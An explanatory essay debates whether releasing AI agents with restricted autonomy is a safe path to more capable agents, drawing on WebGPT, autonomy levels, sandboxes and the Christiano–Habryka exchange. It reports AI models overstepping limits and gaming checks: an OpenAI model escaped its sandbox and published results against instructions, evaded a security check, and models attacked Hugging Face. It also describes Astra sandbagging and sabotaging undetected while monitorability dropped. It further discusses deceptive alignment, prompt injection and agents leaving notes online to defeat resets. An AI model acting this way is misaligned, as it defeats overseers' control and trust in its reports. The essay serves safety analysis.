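# Are AI agents with limited autonomy a safe step toward more capable agents?

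## What limited autonomy means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions with tools. A system that searches for hotels, checks the dates against a calendar and reserves a room is an agent, whereas a chatbot that only recommends a hotel is not. Developers usually restrict agents at first and widen their permissions later. For example, they may let an agent search the web but not buy anything, or let it buy only after a person approves. Researchers disagree about whether this is a safe way to develop more capable agents, partly because they use words loosely.

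Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers define and test agents and found no standard meaning of "agent". OpenAI's definition stresses that the system works independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own use of tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, set conditions for inclusion instead of choosing a definition. For example, a system had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer. The ability to make changes was required even though developers often start by letting a system only search and read, so systems at that stage were left out.

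### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot reserve a room by itself. To turn it into an agent, a developer places it inside an ordinary program, called a harness or scaffold, and describes to it the tools that the program can operate, such as a search engine, a browser, or a payment form. If a user wants a trip to Lisbon, the model writes a request to search for flights. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request, perhaps to open an airline's page, and this repeats until the model reports that the job is done or the program stops the loop.

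The program also supplies the model's memory. The model retains nothing of the task from one call to the next, so the program resends the transcript each time. When the transcript grows too long, the program replaces the older parts with a summary. The model then loses anything the summary leaves out, which can include an instruction about what it must not do. Some programs also let the model save notes to files.

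The model never acts on the outside world directly. It writes requests, and the program carries them out or rejects them. Verbs such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for this process. Staufer and colleagues use these verbs and state that they imply no human-like intention.

### Capability, autonomy and access

Capability is what an agent is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. Autonomy is how much the agent may decide and do without a person's direction or approval. Access is which files, sites, accounts and tools the agent can reach, and whether it can only read them or also change them. An agent is limited if someone has deliberately restricted its actions, access, running time or freedom to act without approval.

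An agent's autonomy can vary separately from its access to tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a developer can choose how much autonomy an agent gets without changing its capability or surroundings. Their example is an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching but has only a calculator. It has a great deal of autonomy and almost no access. An agent that has a browser, a terminal and a dozen other tools but consults its user before every step has little autonomy despite its broad access.

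Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission* that an office employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. Their framework, written for ExxonMobil, begins with a rating of what an agent can do, which sets the upper limit on its permissions. Reviewers then lower the permission level, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. That judgment depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. For example, a coding agent's change to a version-controlled project can be reversed, unlike a command to an industrial chemical process.

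Even people who distinguish what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do can easily confuse the two. Feng and colleagues propose to find an agent's level of autonomy by running it on a benchmark alone, then adding human help until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to permission. They also concede that an agent that could earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Requiring approval reduces the risk only to the extent that the person clicking pays attention to what they approve.

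If a developer limits a highly capable model's autonomy only through permissions, the limit is also easy to remove, because lifting it requires no new technology. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can switch between degrees of oversight by pressing Shift and Tab.

### Five levels, and one trip

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with a request for research on the economic effects of generative AI, but booking a trip shows the same differences. In this example, a user asks an agent to book three nights in Lisbon for a conference, for under 900 euros. The agent has the same model, browser, calendar and payment card at every level.

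At level 1 the user is the operator. She plans the trip and does the searching, and the agent does only what she asks, such as summarising an airline's baggage rules or suggesting a search.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. If she is planning a trip to Lisbon, the agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She has the agent compare flights and chooses the hotel herself. They work at the same time and can see each other's progress, and she can take over the browser if the agent starts looking at Lisbon, Ohio, instead of Lisbon, Portugal.

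At Level 3, she is a consultant. The agent now plans the trip and does most of the work, but asks about her preferences, such as whether she minds a 6 a.m. departure or would pay more to sleep near the venue. She can pause it and send comments, but she may no longer be able to take over herself.

At level 4 she is an approver. Before the agent starts, she marks the actions that need her consent, such as logging in to an account or paying. The agent picks the flight and the hotel without asking what she likes, and comes back to her only when it is stuck or reaches one of those actions. It presents a finished itinerary, which she approves or rejects.

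At level 5 she observes. The agent searches, chooses and pays, and if an airline rejects the card, it looks for another way to complete the booking. She can read the log and shut the agent down, but she cannot steer it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better argument for it in closed environments, where the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside.

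At higher levels of autonomy, a person's last chance to catch a mistake comes later. If the agent has the wrong dates, the user at level 2 will probably see the error in the shared plan. At level 4 she has to notice it on the payment screen, and at level 5 she notices it when the confirmation arrives.

The levels differ much less in what the agent reads. From level 3 upwards, it may read her calendar and dozens of web pages before it asks her anything. Even the level 4 agent in Feng and colleagues' example browses the web and picks its own sources, stopping mainly for logins and keys. The levels grade decisions but indicate little about information-gathering power, meaning permission to search, browse, query or read material that the agent was not given at the start.

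### How people restrict an agent

A set of UT Austin teaching slides reduces agent permissions to two questions: what the agent can access, and when it must ask for permission. Most limits fall under one of the two, though caps on time and money fit neither very well.

| Limit | In the trip example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | May reserve a room, may not cancel existing bookings | The program, if someone wrote a rule; the model alone, if someone only told it |
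| Read-only access | May read the calendar, may not add to it | The program, or the settings of the calendar account |
| Sandbox | Can reach a list of airline and hotel sites and nothing else | The operating system and a network filter |
| Approval | Must stop before paying | The program, if it holds back the payment; the model, if the model judges when to ask |
| Time and spending caps | Stops after 30 minutes or 900 euros | The program, or the card issuer |

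According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, not the model. Instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do, but not what the program allows. If a user denies a whole tool, the program removes it from the list the model sees, so the model ordinarily can't call it. Typing "don't push my code yet" gives weaker protection. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model reads that instruction in the transcript and blocks matching actions, but the instruction can be lost when the program condenses a long transcript, and the actions are then no longer blocked. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to write a rule.

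Rules that block specific commands can also miss variations of them. A rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", the command that uploads code, does not block the same command with an option inserted between the two words. Anthropic therefore tells users not to treat such rules as a security boundary and to add a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, however the command is worded. The one described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* sends all internet traffic through a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox for only 9 of their 30 agents, though some developers may use sandboxes without documenting them.

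Read-only access is the mildest arrangement in the narrow sense that the agent can retrieve material but cannot alter it. Developers still add precautions. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searches a stored index of the web instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that this reduces exposure to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. OpenAI still tells users to regard the results as untrusted.

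Caps on time and money are the simplest limits and the least discussed. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the GPT-4 era, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that agents periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. The tutorial *Claude Code as an Autonomous Agent* describes settings that cap an agent's turns and its spending in dollars.

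More than one party can limit what an agent does, so it may be unclear who should. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable. The company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have chosen not to let it make them. Any of the three might have prevented the loss, so each can blame the others.

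### What agents may do in late 2026

How much an agent can do without approval depends heavily on the product. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues placed ordinary chat assistants at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, once started, continued without stopping for approval. Coding agents have since come to need less approval from users. Claude Code used to ask before most edits and commands, but it now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. In that mode, the agent reads files and edits the project folder without asking, and the reviewing model by default allows web requests that only retrieve material. It blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and the sending of sensitive data to outsiders. According to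 an October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), automatic review also covers most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. As of May 2026, Codex could read, edit and run commands in its own workspace but needed approval to use the network, which users could let a reviewing agent give.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's access does stay the same, but its autonomy increases, in the sense that more happens without a person's approval.

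### What "safe step" could mean

People who call limited agents a safe step may mean different things. The most modest claim is that the limited agents themselves do little harm. Incident counts are direct evidence on this claim, but only if incidents are recorded.

A more ambitious claim is that limited agents help developers make later agents safer. Developers find out where an agent misreads its instructions and which warnings users click past, and they fix these problems while a mistake might only waste a plane ticket. A small, well-documented mishap may be very useful for this purpose. But an agent can be harmless without making later agents safer, if its restrictions keep it out of the situations in which a freer agent would go wrong.

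A limited agent might do no damage, and people might learn a good deal from it, but it could still speed up the arrival of dangerous agents by bringing in revenue and showing competitors what works. Tests of the agent can't settle whether this happens, because it depends on the whole industry.

Whether limited agents are a safe step also depends on the alternative. Developers might otherwise release no agents, or they might keep building more capable models in private and then give them wide powers all at once. Releasing limited agents may look reckless compared with one of these alternatives and careful compared with the other. The question is therefore whether building and releasing agents with restricted autonomy lowers the total danger, from these agents and from the more capable, less restricted ones that follow, compared with what developers would otherwise do.

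Some people argue that limited agents are the safest way to learn how to build capable ones, because people can discover failures while the restrictions keep them small. Others argue that limited agents are already hazardous, because the powers they still have, especially gathering information, are enough to cause harm or prepare for it. A third group argues that the limits should be permanent, and that restricted agents shouldn't be treated as a step toward more capable ones.

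## The case for limited agents as a step

Much of the case for building limited agents first goes back to WebGPT, which OpenAI described in 2021. WebGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web and answer questions with citations. It was very weak by today's standards, but its builders had to decide whether a language model should have live access to the internet at all. Developers still give much the same reasons for releasing agents in stages as OpenAI gave for allowing WebGPT that access.

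### WebGPT

*WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes a model that used a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read the question, part of the current page and the number of actions it had left, then wrote one command. It could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, look for a phrase, go back, or save a passage as a reference. When it ended the search, it wrote an answer from the passages it had saved. It had no command for filling in a form, so it could not post a comment or buy anything.

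GPT-3 had not learned these commands, so people demonstrated them by answering about 6,000 questions with the same browser, and the team trained the model to copy what they did. The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons, each a person's judgment between two of the model's answers to the same question. It used most of these to train a reward model, which scores answers. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that people will prefer one answer to the other. That chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% for an answer that scores one point higher.

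The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write higher-scoring answers. People preferred this model's answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 64 answers. Combining the two methods added little, so the team left reinforcement learning out of the versions it evaluated.

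Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only copied the demonstrators should reach about 50%, so Nakano and colleagues attribute the difference to human feedback. Judges also preferred WebGPT's answers to the forum's top-voted ones 69% of the time. WebGPT did worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For example, it answered that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Overall, 75% of its TruthfulQA answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

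The project also revealed a flaw in the model's training. People judged answers partly by their references, which gave the model an incentive to pick references that looked convincing, even if they misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this and expected more capable models to do it more. They considered live web access very low-risk for a model this weak, but wrote that developers should face a higher burden of proof as models improve. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was working on internal safeguards.

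### Finding failures while they are cheap

WebGPT was partly practice for the harder problem of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is an AI system that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and aligning it means making it pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Hilton (2022), one of WebGPT's leaders, proposed making language models truthful as preparation for this in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. Hilton thought the two problems were similar in structure. For example, in both cases people have to judge work they can't easily check, and even rare failures matter. Researchers working on truthfulness would learn which training methods fail, and their organisations would get practice using the ones that work.

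Hilton considered the worry that such work would encourage researchers to let AI systems out of the "box" that separates them from the outside world. He thought it better to start while the systems were weak. Researchers would discover risks while little was at stake, their employers would learn how to assess those risks, and early projects could set good precedents. He also argued that more capable models need less access to do harm, so only very heavy restrictions would add much safety, and these would make research expensive.

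This last argument also counts against relying on limited agents. If a capable model can do harm with very little access, light restrictions will not protect anyone once models are capable, however much people learned from using limited agents. Hilton thought his approach had an advantage, provided that transformative AI was around 10 to 40 years away, progress was gradual, and alignment did not need vastly more theory.

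He did suggest that researchers should think carefully before training models on tasks that require them to change something in the outside world. Anthropic came close to doing this with "computer use", released in October 2024, which lets a model operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots, moving a cursor and typing. Anthropic had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Customers could run it on computers that were online.

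*Developing a computer use model* explains why Anthropic introduced computer use when it did. Anthropic thought computer use mainly let a model apply skills it already had, and the model still needed only AI Safety Level 2, the company's existing standard of safeguards. Later models might pose catastrophic risks that required Level 3 or 4, and computer use might make those risks worse. Anthropic preferred to deal with the safety problems "before the stakes are too high" rather than first adding computer use to a much more dangerous model. It also wanted early feedback from developers.

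The model's mistakes were indeed minor. In one demonstration it accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage, and in another it stopped working on a coding task and looked at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer skills on which people generally score 70 to 75%. But Anthropic only compares releasing computer use early with releasing it late. Someone who thinks agents should never have this power would include a third option, which is not releasing it at all.

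OpenAI makes the argument more generally for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages so that each release informs the next. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, current systems were useful mainly for practising caution, which is why OpenAI initially withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, which would let developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

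OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, so the argument depends partly on whether they transfer. It also depends on how readily the company stops when something looks wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized OpenAI's statement because he thought it subtly tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

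The best evidence for this approach comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). When OpenAI let some of its staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods, the model did things that the company's tests had not revealed. In one case it got around its sandbox and published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to report them only in an internal channel. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

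OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to improve. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each action in it looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. It saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before its July report.

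This is close to what Hilton hoped for, although the account is OpenAI's own. The harm was small, and the company learned things from use that it had not learned from testing. But it could not fully undo the mistake, because other people had seen the published results and used the method in their own work before OpenAI withdrew them. Learning from these failures also did not prevent a more serious one in the same month, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*.

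### A weaker model with more access

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Nakano and colleagues thank for suggesting WebGPT, made a different argument in 2022. He was answering Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and thought WebGPT pushed AI in a dangerous direction. Christiano thought developers could make a system useful by making the model more capable or by giving it more access to tools and information, and that most of the danger came from capability. A highly capable model might pursue its aims in ways people do not understand, or pretend to be aligned. He therefore thought it better to have a less capable model do useful work with web access than to need a more capable one to do the same work without it.

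Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weaker model with full access has a 0.1% chance of acting harmfully on each task, while a stronger model that does the job equally well from inside a box has a 1% chance. Each harmful act does one unit of damage if nothing contains it. Over 100,000 tasks, the weaker model acts harmfully about 100 times and does about 100 units of damage. The stronger model acts harmfully about 1,000 times, and its damage depends on how much of the harm the box prevents.

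| Share of harm the box prevents | Damage from the stronger, boxed model | Damage from the weaker model with full access |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 100 |
| 85% | 150 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 |
| 95% | 50 | 100 |

The box is the safer choice only if it prevents more than 90% of the harm. In general, if the weaker model acts harmfully with probability *p* and the stronger one with probability *q*, the box must prevent more than 1 − *p*/*q* of the harm. It would have to prevent more than half the harm if the stronger model were twice as likely to act harmfully, and more than 99% if it were a hundred times as likely.

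These figures favour Christiano because they are based on a large difference between the models and on the assumption that giving the weaker model access does not make it more likely to go wrong. If prompt injection raised the weaker model's chance of harmful action from 0.1% to 0.5%, a box would only have to prevent more than half the stronger model's harm. On the other hand, a stronger model might do more damage each time it went wrong and be better at getting out of the box. If each of its uncontained acts did three times as much damage, and the weaker model's chance stayed at 0.1%, the box would have to prevent nearly 97% of the harm.

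Christiano supported several layers of protection, but he thought web access was a small risk compared with the opportunities an AI would need to be useful. He also worried that people would see a boxed AI as safe and build much more capable ones, so that a single leak could be catastrophic. He said his assessment of WebGPT would be very different if the project accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities.

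His argument is a good reason to prefer weaker models with more access if developers choose between capability and access, but they have mostly increased both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. It is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and customers can use it with tools. OpenAI added monitoring and stricter isolation, but it did not limit the model's capability in exchange for wider access.

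### Using agents before the gap grows

Christiano also argued in 2023 that holding back language-model agents could create an overhang of unused capability. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on turning models into agents, he thought, a small later investment could suddenly make AI much more capable. Improving agents early would leave fewer easy gains for later.

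He guessed that if better agents bring AI progress forward by one day now, progress will be about half a day slower later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much for technical safety work once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can study more realistic failures. On these guesses the world breaks even, since it loses one day now and later gets back half a day that is worth twice as much. It would come out well ahead if the later slowdown were 0.9 days, and would lose a full day if there were no slowdown. He thought the value of extra time for making policy was rising even faster.

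Christiano said he was ambivalent about improving agents and would hesitate to speed up that work for the sake of safety. He was much more confident that people should share information about what agents can and cannot do. Developers who underestimate their systems may guard them poorly or wrongly believe that an AI can't tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to react mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration.

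This is a stronger argument for testing agents and publishing the results than for selling agents. The overhang argument is also weaker than it was, because OpenAI and Anthropic now build and sell agents themselves, and presumably fewer of the easy gains remain.

### An older plan to limit the task

The idea of starting with a restricted system is older than language-model agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), he distinguished a task AGI, which carries out short-term goals for its users, from an AGI that plans for the long term and acts on its own. A task AGI asked to paint one car pink would do so and then stop, rather than go on to cover the universe with pink cars.

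The *Task-directed AGI* entry on Arbital, a reference website that covers AI alignment, explains why a task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe. It could ask its users questions before and during a task. The task would have an end, and the system would need only enough power to complete it. Its developers would have to specify what counts as doing the task safely, but not everything that people value. The entry still calls the problem "insanely difficult", compared with "impossibly difficult" for an AGI that acts on its own. It also warns that an obedient system could tempt its users to abuse their power.

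A task AGI would have no reason to continue after finishing its job, even without external restrictions. An ordinary coding agent today may have a time cap and a sandbox, but it might keep working indefinitely if someone removed them. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky thought that even limiting a system's powers would be harder than it looks, because more power helps with almost any goal and a system can often derive a specific ability from more general ones. For example, a system without a chemistry module might still work out chemistry.

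In the discussion under Arbital's entry, Christiano argued that asking people for each goal would soon become impractical, because they would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. They might need advice from other AI systems, and those systems would need human decisions of their own, so the human work could grow exponentially. He preferred a system that predicts what its user would say and only occasionally asks. Yudkowsky replied that predicting human wishes well enough was probably much harder than building a cautious system that can make a burrito and report any large effects it expects.

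If Christiano is right, frequent approval is only temporary, and developers will have to rely on the agent's own judgment as it takes on longer work. The approvals would still be a useful step toward more capable agents if developers learned from them how good that judgment is.

### Agents whose reasoning people can read

Language-model agents might also be safer because people can read their plans. In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this made them much easier to align than agents that learn only from a numerical reward. They gave the example of a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Designers can instead give a language agent the instruction in English, and its language model has enough common sense to rule out flipping the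 brick.

The agents they had in mind keep their goals, observations and plans in text files. In one experiment they describe, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for votes. Anyone could read his plans. If an agent planned to seize power, people or simpler AI systems could notice the plan and shut the agent down.

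Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimated how much this might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI. They started with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's division of the question into six propositions, each with a probability. Because they were asking about the risk once AGI exists, they multiplied only the last four probabilities. Each of these assumes that the preceding propositions are true. They then calculated the result for a large reduction and a modest one.

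| Step | With Carlsmith's probabilities | With a large reduction | With a modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AGI that does not seek power is much harder than building AGI that does | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
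| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The final row depends almost entirely on how much one thinks readable plans reduce the first and third probabilities. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the reductions to illustrate their qualitative judgment and did not measure them. They did not advise anyone to make agents more capable, and they accepted that it might be safer not to build agents at all. But they recommended that developers who build agents anyway choose language agents, and improve the agents' memory and tools before making the underlying model much more capable.

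They considered whether an advanced language model might have its own goals and hide them in a plan for, say, a Valentine's Day party. They thought this unlikely because the model would not know that its answers were controlling an agent, and could only carry out a long-term scheme by writing it into a memory that people can read. The first reason no longer fits how developers work. Anthropic trained Claude specifically to operate a computer, and a program that runs an agent normally gives the model a list of its tools.

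Christiano had similar reasons for thinking that language-model agents are unusually safe. These agents break a large job into steps that people understand, and a language model takes each step roughly as a person would. This lets a weaker model do harder work, which fits his preference for giving weaker models more access. He wrote that these agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared.

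Habryka replied that he expected developers to stop building agents this way and instead train whole agents by reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, rewarding the final result. A model rewarded for results has no particular reason to write out its plan in clear steps, and may do more of its planning internally. Habryka thought this was the fastest way to build capable agents and among the worst for checking and aligning them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had themselves conceded that language agents might struggle with tasks that require practice or experiment, which would give developers an incentive to invest in reinforcement learning.

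Habryka predicted that a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts, would become a less faithful record of its reasoning as models improved. Christiano was willing to bet on the opposite. He expected the advantage of written reasoning and tools over immediate answers to keep growing, and models to go on using steps people could more or less follow, even after reinforcement learning on whole tasks.

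Both turned out to be partly right. Capable models now commonly write chains of thought, which people have found very useful for safety. When OpenAI's long-running model evaded the security check, its aim of getting around the check was written in its chain of thought. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped for this kind of transparency. But the same incidents are evidence against the hope that readable agents would rarely misbehave, and the attempt to obtain private solutions looks very much like reward hacking.

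Reinforcement learning did become an important part of training agents, and reasoning has recently become harder to monitor. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack, meaning that it is harder to detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better, scoring 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this ability compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast.

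OpenAI adds that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour it failed to detect.

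Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause. OpenAI also changed Astra's architecture, using a method called recurrent depth. An ordinary reasoning model passes text through all its layers, writes down a piece of reasoning, and reads that text back in before continuing. A model with recurrent depth can pass information through the same group of layers several times without writing anything in between, so some of its reasoning never appears as text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that monitoring might well get harder, but for reasons that do not depend on such changes. OpenAI's researchers say they limited the method to keep Astra's reasoning readable. Gizmodo noted that Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

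Whatever the cause, less readable reasoning makes limited agents less useful as a step toward more capable ones. Developers can still see that an agent left its sandbox, but if they can't tell why, they will find it harder to prevent the next failure. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

Competition may make this worse. Kahn reports studies in which models with recurrent depth matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90% less computing power, so a company that keeps its models' reasoning fully readable may have higher computing costs than its rivals. Several experts he interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought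 readable.

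## The case that limited agents are hazardous in themselves

In the August 2022 discussion under Hilton's post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Habryka argued that WebGPT was one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had worked on. He granted that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not risky at the model's level of capability. He expected most of the harm to come from imitation, as more researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models to browse. He called this "one of the worst directions for AI to go", and thought that Adept, which was building an agent to operate ordinary software, was already doing something similar.

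Habryka agreed that researchers should look for risky behaviour now rather than later. But he wanted strong safeguards, and he wanted developers to make clear that this kind of research should end soon. He thought WebGPT met neither condition. It searched through Bing, but it could follow any link it found.

### What the training rewards

Habryka worried about training a model in a setting that strongly rewards agency and has many permanent side effects. He did not think "letting the AI out of the box" described this problem well. Suppose a model earns a high score whenever its searches and clicks end in an answer people like. Training then strengthens whatever planning led to that answer, and nobody can check every click. If a click changes something on a real website, the developer can't reset the website like a game. Habryka expected such training to make models more strategic and harder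 to understand, and to encourage deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other aim.

Christiano replied that OpenAI had rewarded WebGPT for answers and browsing that people judged to be good, not for its long-run effects on the internet. A plan that took months to work online would have earned the model no reward, because people compared answers to one question at a time.

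Christiano was mostly right about WebGPT itself. The model could not fill in forms, so it had few ways to cause side effects, and its best version did not use reinforcement learning. Habryka called the project "reinforcement learning on the internet", which describes many later agents better. But he did not think human judgment made the training safe. A model trained to get people's approval for its results may learn to win it in ways they don't notice. WebGPT's convincing but unrepresentative references were a mild case of this.

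Another commenter thought that training on human feedback could also remove useful warnings. If developers train away the failures they can see, they may also prevent the small accidents that would have alerted them to a larger problem. The misbehaviour OpenAI reported in July 2026 was easy to see, so training has not removed all the warnings, but this doesn't show how much misbehaviour remains hidden.

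Habryka's objection also depends on what WebGPT is compared with. He thought the project pushed the field toward systems much harder to align, which would slow down alignment research. Christiano took the alternative to be a model trained only to predict text. He thought such a model would have to be much more intelligent to do equally important work, which made it considerably more likely to become deceptively aligned. He also doubted that companies would all agree to build only text predictors, since that would take far more coordination than agreeing not to scale models past a dangerous point.

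This is a good reply if training models as agents lets developers use less intelligent ones. But developers have both scaled up their models and trained them as agents, so Habryka's concern about agent training remains.

### What a model learns from access

Hilton had argued that only very heavy restrictions would add much safety, and that these would make research expensive. Habryka thought this was backwards. He wrote that if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, developers should restrict its access heavily, even if this is inconvenient.

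He also thought Hilton had overlooked a benefit of milder restrictions. A model without web access has a harder time learning how the outside world works and less opportunity to learn how to manipulate people. Christiano still preferred a slightly less intelligent model with more access.

A third commenter objected that intelligence is not a single quantity. Restricting access largely controls what kind of knowledge a model has, and people might prefer a system that excels at its task but lacks most of the knowledge that would help it gain power. For example, it could know a great deal about protein chemistry and nothing about the security of its own data centre. If this is possible, developers can withhold dangerous knowledge without needing a more intelligent model to compensate.

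A language model without a browser, however, still has most of its general knowledge, though it lacks recent information and practice at getting results from websites. Developers train these models on internet text, which describes people and how they behave, and researchers have even used the models to simulate participants in psychology experiments. To get the full benefit Habryka described, a developer would have to filter the training text, long before deciding what the agent may do.

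Habryka's point about memory is stronger. Many safety plans assume that an AI cannot remember things for long or continue from one run to the next. Habryka thought direct internet access would make this almost impossible to guarantee. An agent that can post text on a public page could leave instructions there and read them in a later run. WebGPT had no command for posting, and an agent with read-only access generally has far fewer ways to leave itself instructions.

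Christiano answered that useful AI systems will work inside companies and help improve other AI systems, which will give them much better opportunities to cause trouble than web access does. He thought an AI uprising would be difficult mostly because of other AI systems, rather than a secure box. By Habryka's account, the researcher Carl Shulman similarly hoped to make AI systems report on one another, but also wanted to deny them resources and reset them periodically. Web access would undermine the resets even if Christiano is otherwise right.

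### Setting a precedent

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton considered a future period when AI could do serious damage but not yet escape a sandbox. Sandboxes would be most valuable then, so it would be unfortunate if developers were already used to connecting their models to the internet. Hilton did not find this argument persuasive but invited a better version.

Habryka replied that this was the main scenario that much alignment research was preparing for. As he understood the plans, companies would box AI systems that were not fully aligned and have them help with alignment research. He quoted a post in which OpenAI said that systems doing this research would not need unrestricted internet access. Another commenter could not think of anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and read the passage as advice about training. Christiano said that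 developers should build an AI that wouldn't stab them when their backs were turned, and that if they couldn't, they shouldn't build one.

Christiano also thought a norm against web access could do harm, because people might trust an isolated model too much. He accepted that small failures can get people used to allowing failure, but thought this argument was often wrong. He expected that if a successor to WebGPT were caught hacking its reward, researchers would learn a lot and there would be almost no direct harm.

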